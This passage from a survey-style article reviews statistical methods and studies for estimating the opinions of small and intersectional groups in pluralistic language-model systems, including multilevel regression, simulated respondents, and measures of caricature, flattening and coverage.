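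In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, Kim (2026) measured how much the regression helps, using a South Korean survey of 8,675 people about media habits such as watching YouTube. Kim divided respondents into 14 cells by sex and age, repeatedly drew small samples, and estimated each cell both from its own respondents alone and with the regression. Compared with the full survey, samples of 50 people in total gave an average error of about 13 points for the cell-only estimates and 8.8 for the regression. With 800 people, the errors were 4.7 and 3.0 points. The regression with 100 people was about as accurate as the cell-only estimates with 384.

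It also gave useful estimates for cells without data. When Kim removed all of a cell's respondents, the average error in predicting that cell was 11.1 points with a sample of 50 and 4.6 with a sample of 800.

However, the methods with the lowest average error did not always have the lowest error in their worst cell. The regression's 95% intervals were also too narrow, containing the full survey's figure only 86% of the time with 50 respondents. With 800 respondents this fell to 82%, because the larger sample narrowed the intervals without removing the bias. Media habits also follow age closely, which should make them easier to predict than opinions on a moral question. Kim cites an earlier study of 89 issues in which MRP's advantage depended on strong predictors and a large enough sample.

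### When nobody has counted the cells

Poststratification needs the number of people in every cell, which official statistics often don't provide. Marbach (2026) explains in *Bounding MrP* that privacy rules usually limit census tables for small areas to a few attributes at a time, and that censuses rarely record party. A builder needs these counts to combine cells into a distributional answer, but can stop after the third step if a cell's opinion profile is enough.

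Researchers can drop the attributes that lack counts, but this may discard the best predictors. They can also multiply population shares, which gave Black Republicans about seven times their real weight in the earlier example. A better method, called raking, starts with the combinations found in a survey and rescales them until the totals match official figures. It still depends on attributes being related in the population as they are in the survey, and researchers often apply one national pattern to every region.

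Marbach instead calculates the lowest and highest results that the known totals allow:

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_c \pi_c\,\theta_c \quad\text{and}\quad \max_{\pi}\sum_c \pi_c\,\theta_c$$

The unknown cell shares $\pi_c$ can take any values that are not negative and add up to the published totals.

In the earlier example of 1,000 adults, 100 were Black and 300 were Republican. Support for the policy was 60% among people who were neither, 70% among Black non-Republicans and 20% among non-Black Republicans. If support is also 70% among Black Republicans, the bounds on total support are 49%, when there are no Black Republicans, and 53%, when there are 100, the most possible. If the effects of race and party add up, 30% of Black Republicans support the policy and total support is 49% however many of them there are.

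Marbach's results for Swiss referendums follow the same pattern. The Swiss census has joint counts for age, gender and education, but party support is known only from each canton's election results. Across four referendums and 26 cantons, the bounds were narrow compared with the differences between cantons. In three of the four, any estimate inside the bounds would have had a smaller average squared error than standard MRP without party. But the regression had no interactions between party and the other attributes, and adding them widened the bounds substantially. Missing counts therefore matter most when a builder thinks a combination of attributes has its own effect on opinion.

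### Recruiting people by intersectional group

A builder can also collect new data, recruiting enough people from each group in advance. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed ratings by 252 people in the United States and India of 1,340 conversations in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. Between 60 and 104 people rated each conversation, for a total of 101,286 ratings.

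In one conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of 25 white raters. Because the groups are so small, the 95% confidence interval for this 34-point gap runs from about 7 to 61 points. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so the gap is probably larger than usual.

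Homan and colleagues then fitted multilevel regressions to all the ratings. A model with only the identities of the rater and the conversation explained 58.8% of the variation. Adding demographic attributes and the phase of data collection raised this to 60.4%. Letting race interact with the other attributes left it at 60.4%, though other measures of fit improved slightly. Still, South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely.

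Some groups had too few raters to measure reliably. Only ten raters were Indigenous. The researchers estimate that the odds of calling a conversation unsafe were 3.12 times as high for Indigenous raters with a high-school education or less as for white raters, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71. Raters judged about 400 conversations each on average, which is enough to describe those ten people well but not Indigenous people in general. To protect privacy, the researchers also merged four Middle Eastern or North African raters with three others into an "Other" category, which doesn't represent a community that could be modeled.

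In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) set quotas for intersectional groups from the start. Their DIVE dataset covers 30 groups defined by two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. They recruited 23 to 25 people per group and kept 637 in total after quality checks. The dataset has 1,000 images, each paired with the prompt that produced it, and each person rated about 50 of them for harm.

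The researchers measured a group's cohesion by dividing the agreement among its members by their agreement with everyone else. A score above 1 means that members agree more with one another than with outsiders. Raters aged 18 to 27 scored only 1.04 as a whole, but Black raters of that age scored 1.39, and Black raters aged 28 to 43 scored 1.30. Of the 31 combinations of two attributes, only these two remained significant after a correction for testing many groups. No combination of gender and age was significant, so for this task the data support dividing some ethnic groups by age, but not dividing age bands by gender.

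Equal quotas give small groups the same precision as large ones, although a builder then needs population weights to estimate overall opinion. But DIVE has only about one rating per group for each image, which is enough to show that a group tends to rate images as more harmful, but not how opinion within the group divides on a particular image.

Quotas also become expensive when the divisions are fine. Rastogi and colleagues paid each rater $22.50. At that rate, paying 100 raters in each of the 21,600 cells would cost $48.6 million, and some cells may not have 100 members willing to take part.

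### Scarce answers and scarce text

Partial pooling works on numbers, so it helps when a builder has few survey answers from a group, but not when the builder has little of the group's writing. A community's posts can't be averaged with the nation's to produce a text that represents the community. No remedy for scarce text is as well established as MRP is for scarce survey answers.

The closest equivalent is to share most of a model among communities. A builder can train it on a broad group's text first and then on the small group's, or train one model on every community with a label for each, as Kumar and colleagues did with subreddits. When the model writes for a small community, it can then use grammar, facts and arguments it learned from the others. But nobody has a formula for how much it should draw on them, and the builder can't tell from the output how much it did. The output also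 lacks the margin of error that comes with a survey estimate, and a model trained on twenty people's posts may write as fluently as one trained on the posts of twenty thousand.

Builders sometimes leave out a group when they lack text for it, as Koniaris and colleagues did with the smallest affiliations. Wu and Bodhwani note that no later weighting can recover a community missing from the pool.

Another option is to estimate a group's opinions from survey answers, with pooling, and have a general model write the arguments. This is close to what Zhao and colleagues did for the two American parties. The survey answers provide some evidence for the opinions, but not for the reasons the model gives. A pooled estimate might show that 63% of a group opposes assisted dying, but not whether they object on religious grounds or because they distrust hospitals.

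### Many raters, similar answers

Data from a large number of people can also be too sparse if the questions give them little to disagree about. Many developers collect preferences by having a model write several answers to a prompt and asking people to choose one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, but if all the answers are secular, their choices can't show this.

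The researchers surveyed nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts. Three of the answers were deliberately different, for example one traditional, one secular and one balanced. Choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English answers were almost all secular and focused on self-expression, and matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

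Drawing several answers from the same model didn't solve the problem. On average, a set of four contained a traditional answer only 15% of the time. When the researchers instead asked a model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

The next experiment tested whether training could teach a model a chosen value, such as traditionalism. A judge model always picked the answer closest to that value, so the preferences were consistent and only the answers it chose from changed. Models fine-tuned on similar answers beat the original model only about half the time, which is close to chance, even when the answers came from 21 different models. Those fine-tuned on varied answers won about 70% to 90% of the time.

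The researchers used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, in which 3,603 people (a separate group from the 15,000) made 233,319 comparisons. At least 10 people judged the same answers for 2,582 of the prompts. A builder can therefore see how people divide on one of these prompts, but ten people are too few to compare groups on it.

### Filling empty cells with language models

In 2023, when fewer than 10% of people answered even the best telephone polls, Simmons and Hare hoped that language models could help estimate the opinions of groups that surveys barely reach. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) makes a stronger case for using models, since a study of 100 people has about a 52% chance of detecting a small effect and a model can supply more responses for almost nothing. By the same formula, 400 responses would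 give about a 98% chance.

The calculation holds only if the model's responses follow the same distribution as people's. If 50% of a group supports a policy and a model simulates 60% support, 10,000 simulated answers give a margin of error of one point around the wrong figure. In an audit of 37 models, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) fitted a regression to each model's simulated respondents and used it to predict real people's performance from their attitudes and engagement. For 20 of the models, the predictions were worse than predicting the average for everyone.

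Intersectional groups are the most likely to have no data, and models prompted to represent them tend to ignore one of the identities. Rastogi and colleagues prompted a small four-billion-parameter model to rate images as a member of each DIVE group. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and the group's real ratings averaged only 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement, though a larger model might do better.

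Kim compared simulated respondents with pooling in cells that had no real respondents. The pooling methods did better in 22 of 40 comparisons, the simulated respondents did better in 10, and 8 were unclear. The simulated respondents beat only a simple form of pooling that ignores age and sex, and never clearly beat the multilevel regression. Using their answers directly as the estimate for an empty cell gave an error of about 14.4 points regardless of sample size, because there were no real answers to correct it. With 800 respondents, using the overall average instead reduced the error to 12.1 points.

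The simulated answers were more useful as an additional predictor in the regression, which can then use the other cells to estimate how much weight to give those answers. With 50 respondents, adding answers simulated with Google's Gemini reduced the error for empty cells from 11.1 to 8.3 points, while answers from another model, EXAONE, reduced it only to 10.3. With 800 respondents, Gemini's answers reduced the error by less than one point. Kim added this test after seeing the main results, so it needs repeating on other data, especially on political and moral opinions.

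Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, also use predictions alongside real answers. They predict an answer for everyone in a large census file and then correct the average with a survey:

$$\hat\mu = \bar f_{\text{census}} + \left(\bar Y_{\text{survey}} - \bar f_{\text{survey}}\right)$$

Here $\bar f$ is an average predicted answer and $\bar Y$ is an average real one. The first term covers everyone in the census file. The second term, in brackets, is the average difference between the survey respondents' real and predicted answers. It removes the predictor's overall bias. Across 83 questions from two American surveys, using statistical models trained on survey data improved precision as much as adding about 7% to 12% more respondents would. Language models gave smaller gains.

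This correction doesn't work for an empty cell, because there are no respondents to calculate the second term from. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) proposes a different correction, but it assumes that every kind of person has some chance of answering the survey. Language models can therefore somewhat improve estimates from a small sample, but they can't show what a group thinks if nobody has asked its members.

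### Tests for a finer division

Wu and Bodhwani suggest several checks before a builder divides a population more finely. The simplest is to report how many respondents are in each cell, because a dataset that records age, religion and party may still have almost nobody with a particular combination of the three.

They also recommend comparing coarse and fine estimates on the same questions. Whether the finer estimate is better depends on the subgroup's size and how much it differs from the broader group. If opinion is close to evenly split and the broader group's figure is precise, a subgroup that differs by 10 points needs more than 25 respondents for its own figure to be more accurate. A 5-point difference requires more than 100, and a 2-point difference more than 625. The builder doesn't know the true difference in advance, but can set aside some members of the subgroup and test which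 figure better predicts their answers.

If the system will represent combinations that the survey didn't reach, the builder should test it on combinations deliberately left out of the data, as Kim did. Good results for age and gender separately don't guarantee good results for young women. A builder who uses partial pooling should state what the estimates are pooled towards and how strongly, because users may otherwise mistake a similarity between a small group and the majority that pooling produced for a finding about the group.

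The last check uses questions on which groups agree. In Durmus and colleagues' data, for example, Russians and Americans agree on the question about sex between unmarried adults. If separate Russian and American models gave clearly different answers to that question, the division would be adding a disagreement that the two populations don't have.

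## Caricature and flattening

A pool can show a difference between groups that does not exist, or hide a real one. Researchers have found both errors in language models. Their results can look contradictory because studies often merge two questions: whether groups differ from each other too much or too little, and whether members of the same group disagree too much or too little.

### Four ways to be wrong

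Suppose two groups of equal size rate assisted dying from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). The table compares their own ratings with those from four hypothetical systems. The standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread around the group's average, and the last column uses the earlier division of variance into between-group and within-group parts.

| | Group averages | Standard deviation in each group | Variance explained by membership |
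|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 6.5 and 4.5 | 2 | 20% |
| Gap too large, too little disagreement | 7.5 and 3.5 | 1 | 80% |
| Gap too large, too much disagreement | 7.5 and 3.5 | 3 | 31% |
| Gap too small, too little disagreement | 6 and 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Gap too small, too much disagreement | 6 and 5 | 3 | 3% |

The system that halves both the gap and the standard deviation still gets the share of variance explained by membership right, even though its gap and standard deviation are both wrong. A system with the real averages but a standard deviation of 1 would get the gap right and the share wrong, because membership would explain 50% of the variance.

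Both errors can come from giving every member of a group the majority's answer, as can happen when each community writes one comment. This hides disagreement within the groups and can exaggerate or erase the difference between them. If 55% of one group and 45% of another support a policy, the gap grows from 10 points to 100. If the figures are 75% and 55%, it shrinks from 20 points to zero.

### CoMPosT, an early test of caricature

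*CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) tested GPT-4's writing for caricature. When asked for a nonbinary person's forum comments on computers and electronics, GPT-4 wrote about identity and activism, but when asked for comments by "a person", it wrote about computers.

Their method has three steps. First, they generated two sets of texts as baselines, one by "a person" on the topic and one by the persona on no particular topic. Next, they generated 100 texts by the persona on the topic and trained a classifier to distinguish them from those by "a person". If the classifier can't tell them apart, there is no caricature, but there may be none even if it can, because real groups do write differently about some subjects.

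The third step measures exaggeration. The researchers found the words that distinguish the two baselines from each other. They used these words to define a scale that runs from the topic to the persona, and placed every text on it by its meaning. The score is

$$E = \frac{s_{\text{both}} - s_{\text{topic}}}{s_{\text{persona}} - s_{\text{topic}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{both}}$ is the average position of texts with both a persona and a topic, $s_{\text{topic}}$ of texts with only a topic, and $s_{\text{persona}}$ of texts with only a persona. The score is 0 if the persona writes about the topic as anyone would, and 1 if the persona's texts are as much about identity as if they had no topic.

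In the forum setting, the scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. Broad, uncontroversial topics such as health produced more exaggeration, and the scores fell steadily as Cheng and colleagues made the health topics more specific. A builder may therefore get less caricature by asking a community model whether a doctor should be allowed to prescribe a lethal drug to a dying patient than by asking it about assisted dying in general.

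The test compares GPT-4 only with itself, so it can't show whether real nonbinary people would also have mentioned their identity. It can also miss stereotypes. The simulated women scored low for caricature even though one of their typical comments praised a new vacuum cleaner.

### Misportrayal and narrow answers

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) then compared models with people. The researchers recruited 3,200 participants and studied 16 identities in the United States, defined by race, gender, age, disability, or race and gender together. Some participants answered open questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then prompted four models from 2023, including GPT-4, with the same identities and collected 100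 answers from each source.

They say a model misportrays a group when its answers are closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own words. They tested this with six similarity measures, which gives 24 comparisons per identity for a question put to all four models. The table shows in how many comparisons the models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations.

| Identity | "What is it like to be [identity]?" | Two political questions |
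|---|---|---|
| White | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Nonbinary | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |

Portrayals of women and members of Generation Z were also closer to outsiders' imitations in just over half of the political comparisons. The six measures use the same texts, so the counts are not independent evidence. There was no such effect in judgements of whether a message was toxic, where the identity in the prompt made little difference.

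When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it dwelt on not being able to see pictures of crowds at the border. A model could match the group's average opinion and internal disagreement exactly and still give reasons like this. In a pool, such misportrayal does the most harm in an Overton answer, where users read the arguments and may take them for the community's own.

Wang and colleagues also found flattening within groups. They sorted the answers to each question into five categories, and 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to cover only three. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than real members of the group. For instance, the models often described nonbinary people as frustrated that others ignore their pronouns, while one participant explained that he uses both "he" and "they".

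### The stereotyping index

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measured how strongly identity predicts opinion in simulated answers. Their stereotyping index is

$$\Delta\eta^2 = \eta^2_{\text{model}} - \eta^2_{\text{human}}$$

where $\eta^2$ is the share of variance that group membership explains. A positive value means that knowing someone's group says more about their answer in the simulation than it does in reality.

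The human answers come from 10 questions in the General Social Survey, which covers American attitudes (14,704 respondents from 2016 to 2024), and 16 in the World Values Survey (91,774 respondents in 63 countries). Four models, two versions of Claude and two of Llama, received real respondents' demographic profiles and either picked an answer or gave a probability for each option.

In the American data, political views explain about 10% of the variance in attitudes to gender roles, but in the models' answers they explain 60% to 69%. For confidence in banks, they explain about 1.5% in the data and up to 67% in the models' answers. In each political group, between 13% and 24% of people have a great deal of confidence in banks, so a user of the simulation would see a political divide that hardly exists.

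These are extreme cases. The median index for the American questions was only 0.03 to 0.10, depending on the model and prompt, and part of that may be chance. The human shares come from the full surveys, but the models answered for only about 100 people per question. In a sample of that size, seven political groups would appear to explain about 6% of the variance even if politics made no difference, which is too little to account for a rise from 10% to 60%.

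The index alone doesn't show whether a model exaggerates the gap between groups or reduces disagreement within them. If disagreement within political groups stayed the same, the gaps between their averages would have to be about four times as large to raise the share from 10% to 60–69%. Doubling the gaps and halving the standard deviations within groups would have the same effect.

Chen and colleagues therefore also measured the gap between the highest and lowest group on each question. With single answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median gap was 2.3 times the real one in the American survey and 2.5 times in the worldwide one. Small samples exaggerate these gaps too, but some of the errors are far too large for that to be the cause. Opinions on how much responsibility the government should take for people's welfare differ by under 5 points between education levels, but by 74 points in the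 model's answers.

The researchers also compared the models with simple statistical methods to see whether the simulations add anything. One looks up the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. Another is a logistic regression trained on the same attributes. The table shows how often each method predicted an individual's exact answer.

| | American survey | World Values Survey |
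|---|---|---|
| Demographic lookup | 58.9% | 38.8% |
| Best language model | 58.9% | 27.7% |

The regression did even better on the American survey, at 62.2%. These methods need survey answers to the same question, which a builder often doesn't have, but when those answers exist, a table of them predicts individuals at least as well as a prompted model.

### Cultural Divergence Preservation

Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, looked only at differences between countries. For each question, they averaged the countries' answer distributions and measured how far each country lies from that average:

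$$\text{CD} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \text{JS}(P_{ik}, M_k), \qquad \text{CDP} = \frac{\text{CD}_{\text{simulated}}}{\text{CD}_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $m$ is the number of countries, $n$ is the number of questions, $P_{ik}$ is country $i$'s distribution of answers to question $k$, $M_k$ is the average distribution for that question, and JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. A CDP above 100% means the simulated countries differ too much, and a CDP below 100% means they differ too little.

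The percentages make the errors look larger than they are, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. If 60% of people in one country and 40% in another support a policy, and a system predicts 70% and 30%, the predicted gap is twice the real one, but the CDP is about 415%.

The researchers simulated 300 people per country with four open models and three kinds of prompt. They used six World Values Survey questions in six countries and a 50-item personality test in three. The table's middle column covers both surveys and all four models, and the last two columns cover only Qwen3.5-27B on the World Values Survey.

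| Prompt | CDP, all models | CDP, Qwen3.5-27B | Average divergence from real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 184–501% | 439% | 0.247 |
| Short persona, expanded by a model | 44–99% | 61% | 0.123 |
| Detailed persona | 14–59% | 27% | 0.085 |

The same model exaggerated the differences between countries with one prompt and flattened them with another. The detailed personas flattened these differences the most but diverged least from real answers, so a builder who looked only at accuracy would have chosen that prompt.

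The six countries' real answers are not very far apart. When Chae and colleagues replaced each country's real distribution with the average of all six, the resulting error was only 9% of the typical error in their simulations. A pool can therefore lose all the differences between its communities with little effect on its accuracy score.

The prompts may explain both extremes. In the country-only prompt, the researchers told the model to be "an average human being" from that country, using the same words for all 300 simulated citizens. If the model repeats one typical answer, two countries whose typical answers differ at all will appear to disagree completely. The detailed personas had a religion, a political leaning and many other traits, but the researchers drew these from the same list for every country. A simulated Kenyan was therefore as likely to be religious as a simulated Australian,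 which would remove real differences between Kenya and Australia.

A CDP of 100% doesn't guarantee that each country has the right answers, because the score can stay the same if two countries swap places. This is a realistic danger, since *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026) cites research in which links between people's characteristics and their simulated answers sometimes pointed in the wrong direction.

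### One answer for each subgroup

The philosopher Martin Heidegger used "das Man", often translated as "the they", for the anonymous public whose views people adopt without reflection. Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, argue that a model given a persona answers like this public. They divided respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies, a large political survey, into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion. They had GPT-4 and three Llama models answer questions about abortion and unauthorised immigration as each subgroup.

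The table shows the share of subgroups in which more than 95% of the answers, or of the model's probability, went to a single option.

| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Survey respondents | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 80% | nearly 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 40% | nearly 100% |

The survey figures overstate how uniform the real subgroups are. The 6,475 respondents average about 16 per subgroup, but they are spread very unevenly, so many subgroups must be much smaller. A subgroup with one respondent always looks unanimous. The real gap between people and models is therefore wider than the table suggests, and the 70-billion-parameter model's apparent match on abortion is probably not real.

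Li and colleagues also tested models for what they call structural consistency, using personas with zero to four attributes. A model is consistent in this sense if its answers for narrow groups, weighted by size, add up to its answers for the broad group that contains them, as they do in a survey.

Adding attributes to the personas worked badly for questions about abortion. With up to three attributes (sex, race and education), the leading answer from GPT-4 and the largest Llama model was that a woman should always be able to choose, which about half of the real respondents also chose. When the personas also had a religion, the leading answer became that abortion should be legal only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, which 23% of the real respondents chose. The models may have overestimated how closely believers follow their religion's teaching. For GPT-4, the chance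 that a simulated woman's answer matched a real woman's fell from about 0.5 with sex alone to about 0.35 with all four attributes.

The immigration answers were more consistent mainly because the models gave nearly every subgroup the same answer. Consistency across levels is therefore not evidence that a pool represents its communities well.

### Why the results differ

Models can vary too little in their answers and still exaggerate differences, which explains some of the conflict between these findings. Wang and colleagues and Li and colleagues found too little disagreement within groups. Chen and colleagues found that group membership explains too much of the variation in answers. This is partly the same finding, because that share rises when disagreement within groups falls. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) lists six studies that found too little variance in models'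 answers. It also notes that when models repeat human experiments, the effects are usually larger than those found in people.

The models' tendency to give each subgroup's majority answer explains much of this pattern. On abortion, subgroups have different majorities, so this tendency exaggerates the gaps between them. On immigration, 55% of all respondents chose a path to citizenship with conditions, and the models gave the same answer for almost every subgroup.

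Prompts account for much of what remains. By changing only the prompt, Chae and colleagues moved the same model from exaggerating differences between countries to flattening them. The effect of the answer format is less predictable. When Chen and colleagues asked for probabilities instead of one answer, the models came much closer to the population's overall distribution. The median stereotyping index on the World Values Survey fell from 0.136 to 0.054 for the larger Llama model, but only from 0.107 to 0.103 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

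Using a larger model doesn't solve the problem, since in tests by Chen and colleagues the larger model in each family usually had the higher stereotyping index. Training after the initial stage seems to matter more than size. In next-token training, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, so if 60% of the answers in the data are "yes", the model should learn to give "yes" a probability of 60%. This counts against Li and colleagues' suggestion that models favour the majority answer because it is the best way to maximise correct guesses. Models more likely learn to favour a single answer in later training on the answers that people prefer.

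In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity that different personas produce in a model. As they added attributes to the personas, the average distance between personas shrank by about 35% in a base model with 72 billion parameters and by 59% in the version trained to follow instructions.

### Whether finer groups help

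That experiment also suggests that more specific personas can end up more alike. In the instruction-tuned model, the average distance between personas fell from 14.38 when they had only an age and a gender to 5.90 with the richest descriptions. Longer prompts alone did not explain the drop. Distances inside a model don't measure differences of opinion, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues also compared the models' answers with people's. They chose pairs of subgroups that strongly disagree in reality and checked whether the pairs that disagreed most were also furthest apart in the simulation. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30 across models and tasks. A high correlation is harder to find when every pair disagrees strongly, but a model that represented the subgroups well should still have produced consistently positive correlations.

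Dividing a population into finer groups can improve the prediction for the whole population, even when the system caricatures every group. Suppose 60% of a community supports assisted dying, with 90% support in one half and 30% in the other. A system that always gives a group's majority answer predicts 100% support if it treats the community as one group. If it treats the halves separately, it predicts 100% in one and 0% in the other, or 50% overall, which is much closer to 60%. But it also exaggerates the gap between the halves, predicting 100 points instead of 60. If support were 65% in one half and 55% in the other, dividing the community would not change the prediction, because both halves have the same majority answer.

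Li and colleagues propose using this effect deliberately. Their method, synthetic variation, queries a model about every subgroup within a group and averages the answers, weighted by subgroup size. This produces more varied answers on some questions, but it can also make them less accurate, as their abortion results show, because the averages include any error that an added label introduces.

The choice of attributes matters more than their number. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that combinations such as education with gender kept simulated groups' answers closer to real people's, while adding political identity or income often made the match worse. Builders need not avoid dividing by party, which separates real opinions well. But a party label may need supporting survey data, especially when the prompt contains other labels, since models tend to use only one identity when a prompt combines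 two.

### Training on a community's own text

Wang and colleagues argue that models misportray groups because most online text isn't linked to its author's identity. Text that mentions blind people, for example, is often written by people who aren't blind. Wang and colleagues make no claim about models trained on text that is linked to its authors' identities, as the trained community models in a pool are. Such training should reduce misportrayal, since the model learns its reasons from members of the community. None of the studies here has tested this by comparing a trained community model with both members and outsiders' imitations of them.

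The evidence on the other two errors is mixed. Fine-tuned models often overstated disagreement within a group in the comparison by Williams et al. Differences between countries shrank in the survey-trained models of Cao et al. and Agarwal et al.

*Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes a system that takes learning from members' own words much further. The company Semilattice built this "mixture of minds" to predict the opinions of small merchants who take card payments in person. The system learns to recognise authors by their writing and clusters public text around a set of people who have written a lot. Each cluster gets its own LoRA add-on to a 12-billion-parameter model. Semilattice trained 420 add-ons and kept 400.

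A language model extracted survey-style questions and answers from the merchants' texts, and the newest fifth of each cluster's records served as the test. Accuracy on questions with ordered options was

$$A = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|\hat y_i - y_i|}{R}$$

Here $\hat y_i$ is the predicted answer, $y_i$ is the real one, $N$ is the number of answers and $R$ is the distance between the lowest and highest options. On a seven-point scale, a prediction of 6 scores 0.83 when the real answer is 5.

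The median cluster scored 0.775, compared with 0.717 to 0.748 for three earlier systems, although those scores came from different people and questions. On multiple-choice questions, the median cluster was right 67.9% of the time. The predictions were slightly too positive on average and varied widely around the real answers, with a typical standard deviation of 1.85 scale positions. Dahiya estimates that people who answer the same question twice vary by about 1.27 positions on a five-point scale.

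These scores are weak evidence about caricature or flattening. If real answers were spread evenly over a five-point scale, a system that always answered 3 would score 0.70 despite having no variety. Dahiya doesn't report whether the clusters differ from each other as much as the merchants do, and acknowledges that accuracy for the whole population hasn't yet been shown.

The method may also favour uniform communities. Clusters with conflicting statements trained poorly, and the company dropped those that failed to converge. If members of the dropped clusters really disagreed with each other, the pool lost some of the variation it was meant to preserve. Clusters based on writing also have no obvious population weights.

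### Changing the prompt or the sampling

Simpler remedies change the wording of a prompt or how each word is selected from the model's predictions. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as Darnell Pierre, because names appear beside people's own writing more often than labels do. This usually moved answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups said, but it helped less for white personas.

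*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* compares nine prompt formats across five models and 15 combinations of race and gender. Using surnames and presenting the identity as answers in an interview both reduced stereotyped wording, compared with telling the model "You are a Hispanic woman". Both also usually made the answers within a group more varied. On survey questions the gains were small. In the model that matched people best, the interview format reduced the average distance from real opinions from about 0.14 to 0.12, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The interview format did not stop the largest model from concentrating its answers, and in 88% of cases that model put more than 99.9% of its probability on one option.

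Names also have associations that a builder doesn't intend. Some models treated surnames common among Black Americans as those of people living in France. The technique also can't be used for many communities in a pool, because surnames don't identify people as Republicans or gardeners.

Another option is to raise the model's temperature setting, which makes it choose less likely words more often. Wang and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 1.0 to 1.4. At 1.4 the text was nonsense, but it still varied less in meaning than people's answers did.

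A builder who only wants more varied ideas may not need demographic labels. Wang and colleagues compared them with personality types, astrological signs and invented people with pets and favourite meals. In every model, one or more of these alternatives produced answers at least as varied as demographic identities did. This supports the suspicion that some of the benefit of cells in Demographic Pluralism comes from varied prompts. But astrological signs can't show what any community thinks, so they can't replace demographic labels in a steerable or distributional answer.

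In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents agreed with each other more than people did, but they correctly predicted the direction of group differences for three of the four attributes tested. Fine-tuning on an earlier round of the survey taught the model which questions divide people most, but it still underestimated how divided they are.

A pool could have the right gaps and the right amount of disagreement on every question and still be a caricature if answers to different questions go together in the wrong way. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites research in which neither persona prompts nor fine-tuning reproduced how people's answers to different World Values Survey questions go together. In another study it cites, simulated philosophers' opinions were too closely linked across questions,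 and further training only partly corrected this. A pool with that fault would have too few voters who, for example, oppose abortion and want higher taxes.

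## Coverage and weighting: what a finer pool adds to the answer

A builder adds a community model in the hope that the answer will include a view it would otherwise miss. Coverage measures whether this happens. It is the share of the views people really hold on a question that appears in the answer. Wu and Bodhwani pair it with validity, the share of the views in the answer that people really hold. If $O_H$ is the set of views people hold and $O_M$ is the set of views in the answer, then

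$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_H|}, \qquad \text{Validity} = \frac{|O_M \cap O_H|}{|O_M|}$$

Here $|O_M \cap O_H|$ is the number of views that appear in both sets.

Suppose people hold five views on assisted dying. Some would allow it for any adult who suffers unbearably, some only for the terminally ill, and some only after palliative care has failed. Others would never allow it, either because they believe life is sacred or because old and disabled people could feel pressure to die. An answer covers "any suffering adult", "terminally ill only" and the sanctity of life. It also says that every doctor should have to take part, which nobody believes. Its coverage is 3/5 and its validity is 3/4. The table shows what one more community model could do to this answer.

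| Model added | Its comment | Coverage | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 60% | 75% |
| A disability forum | People could feel pressure to die | 80% | 80% |
| Evangelicals | Life is sacred | 60% | 75% |
| A group the model knows only by its label | A stereotype that no member believes | 60% | 60% |

The evangelical model may be perfectly accurate, but it repeats an argument already in the answer. The stereotype shows why coverage should be considered together with validity, since a system that listed every opinion it could invent would lose validity but never coverage.

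Both measures depend on when two statements count as the same view. If the builder merged the two reasons for "never" into one view, the original answer would cover three views out of four, and the disability forum would add nothing. Researchers also have to decide what counts as a view. When extracting opinions, *More Is Not More* (2026) includes judgments, causal claims and recommendations, but excludes plain facts and empty hedges such as "It's complex". By that standard, some of the cautious comments that community models write would add very little.

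### Asking people whether an answer represents them

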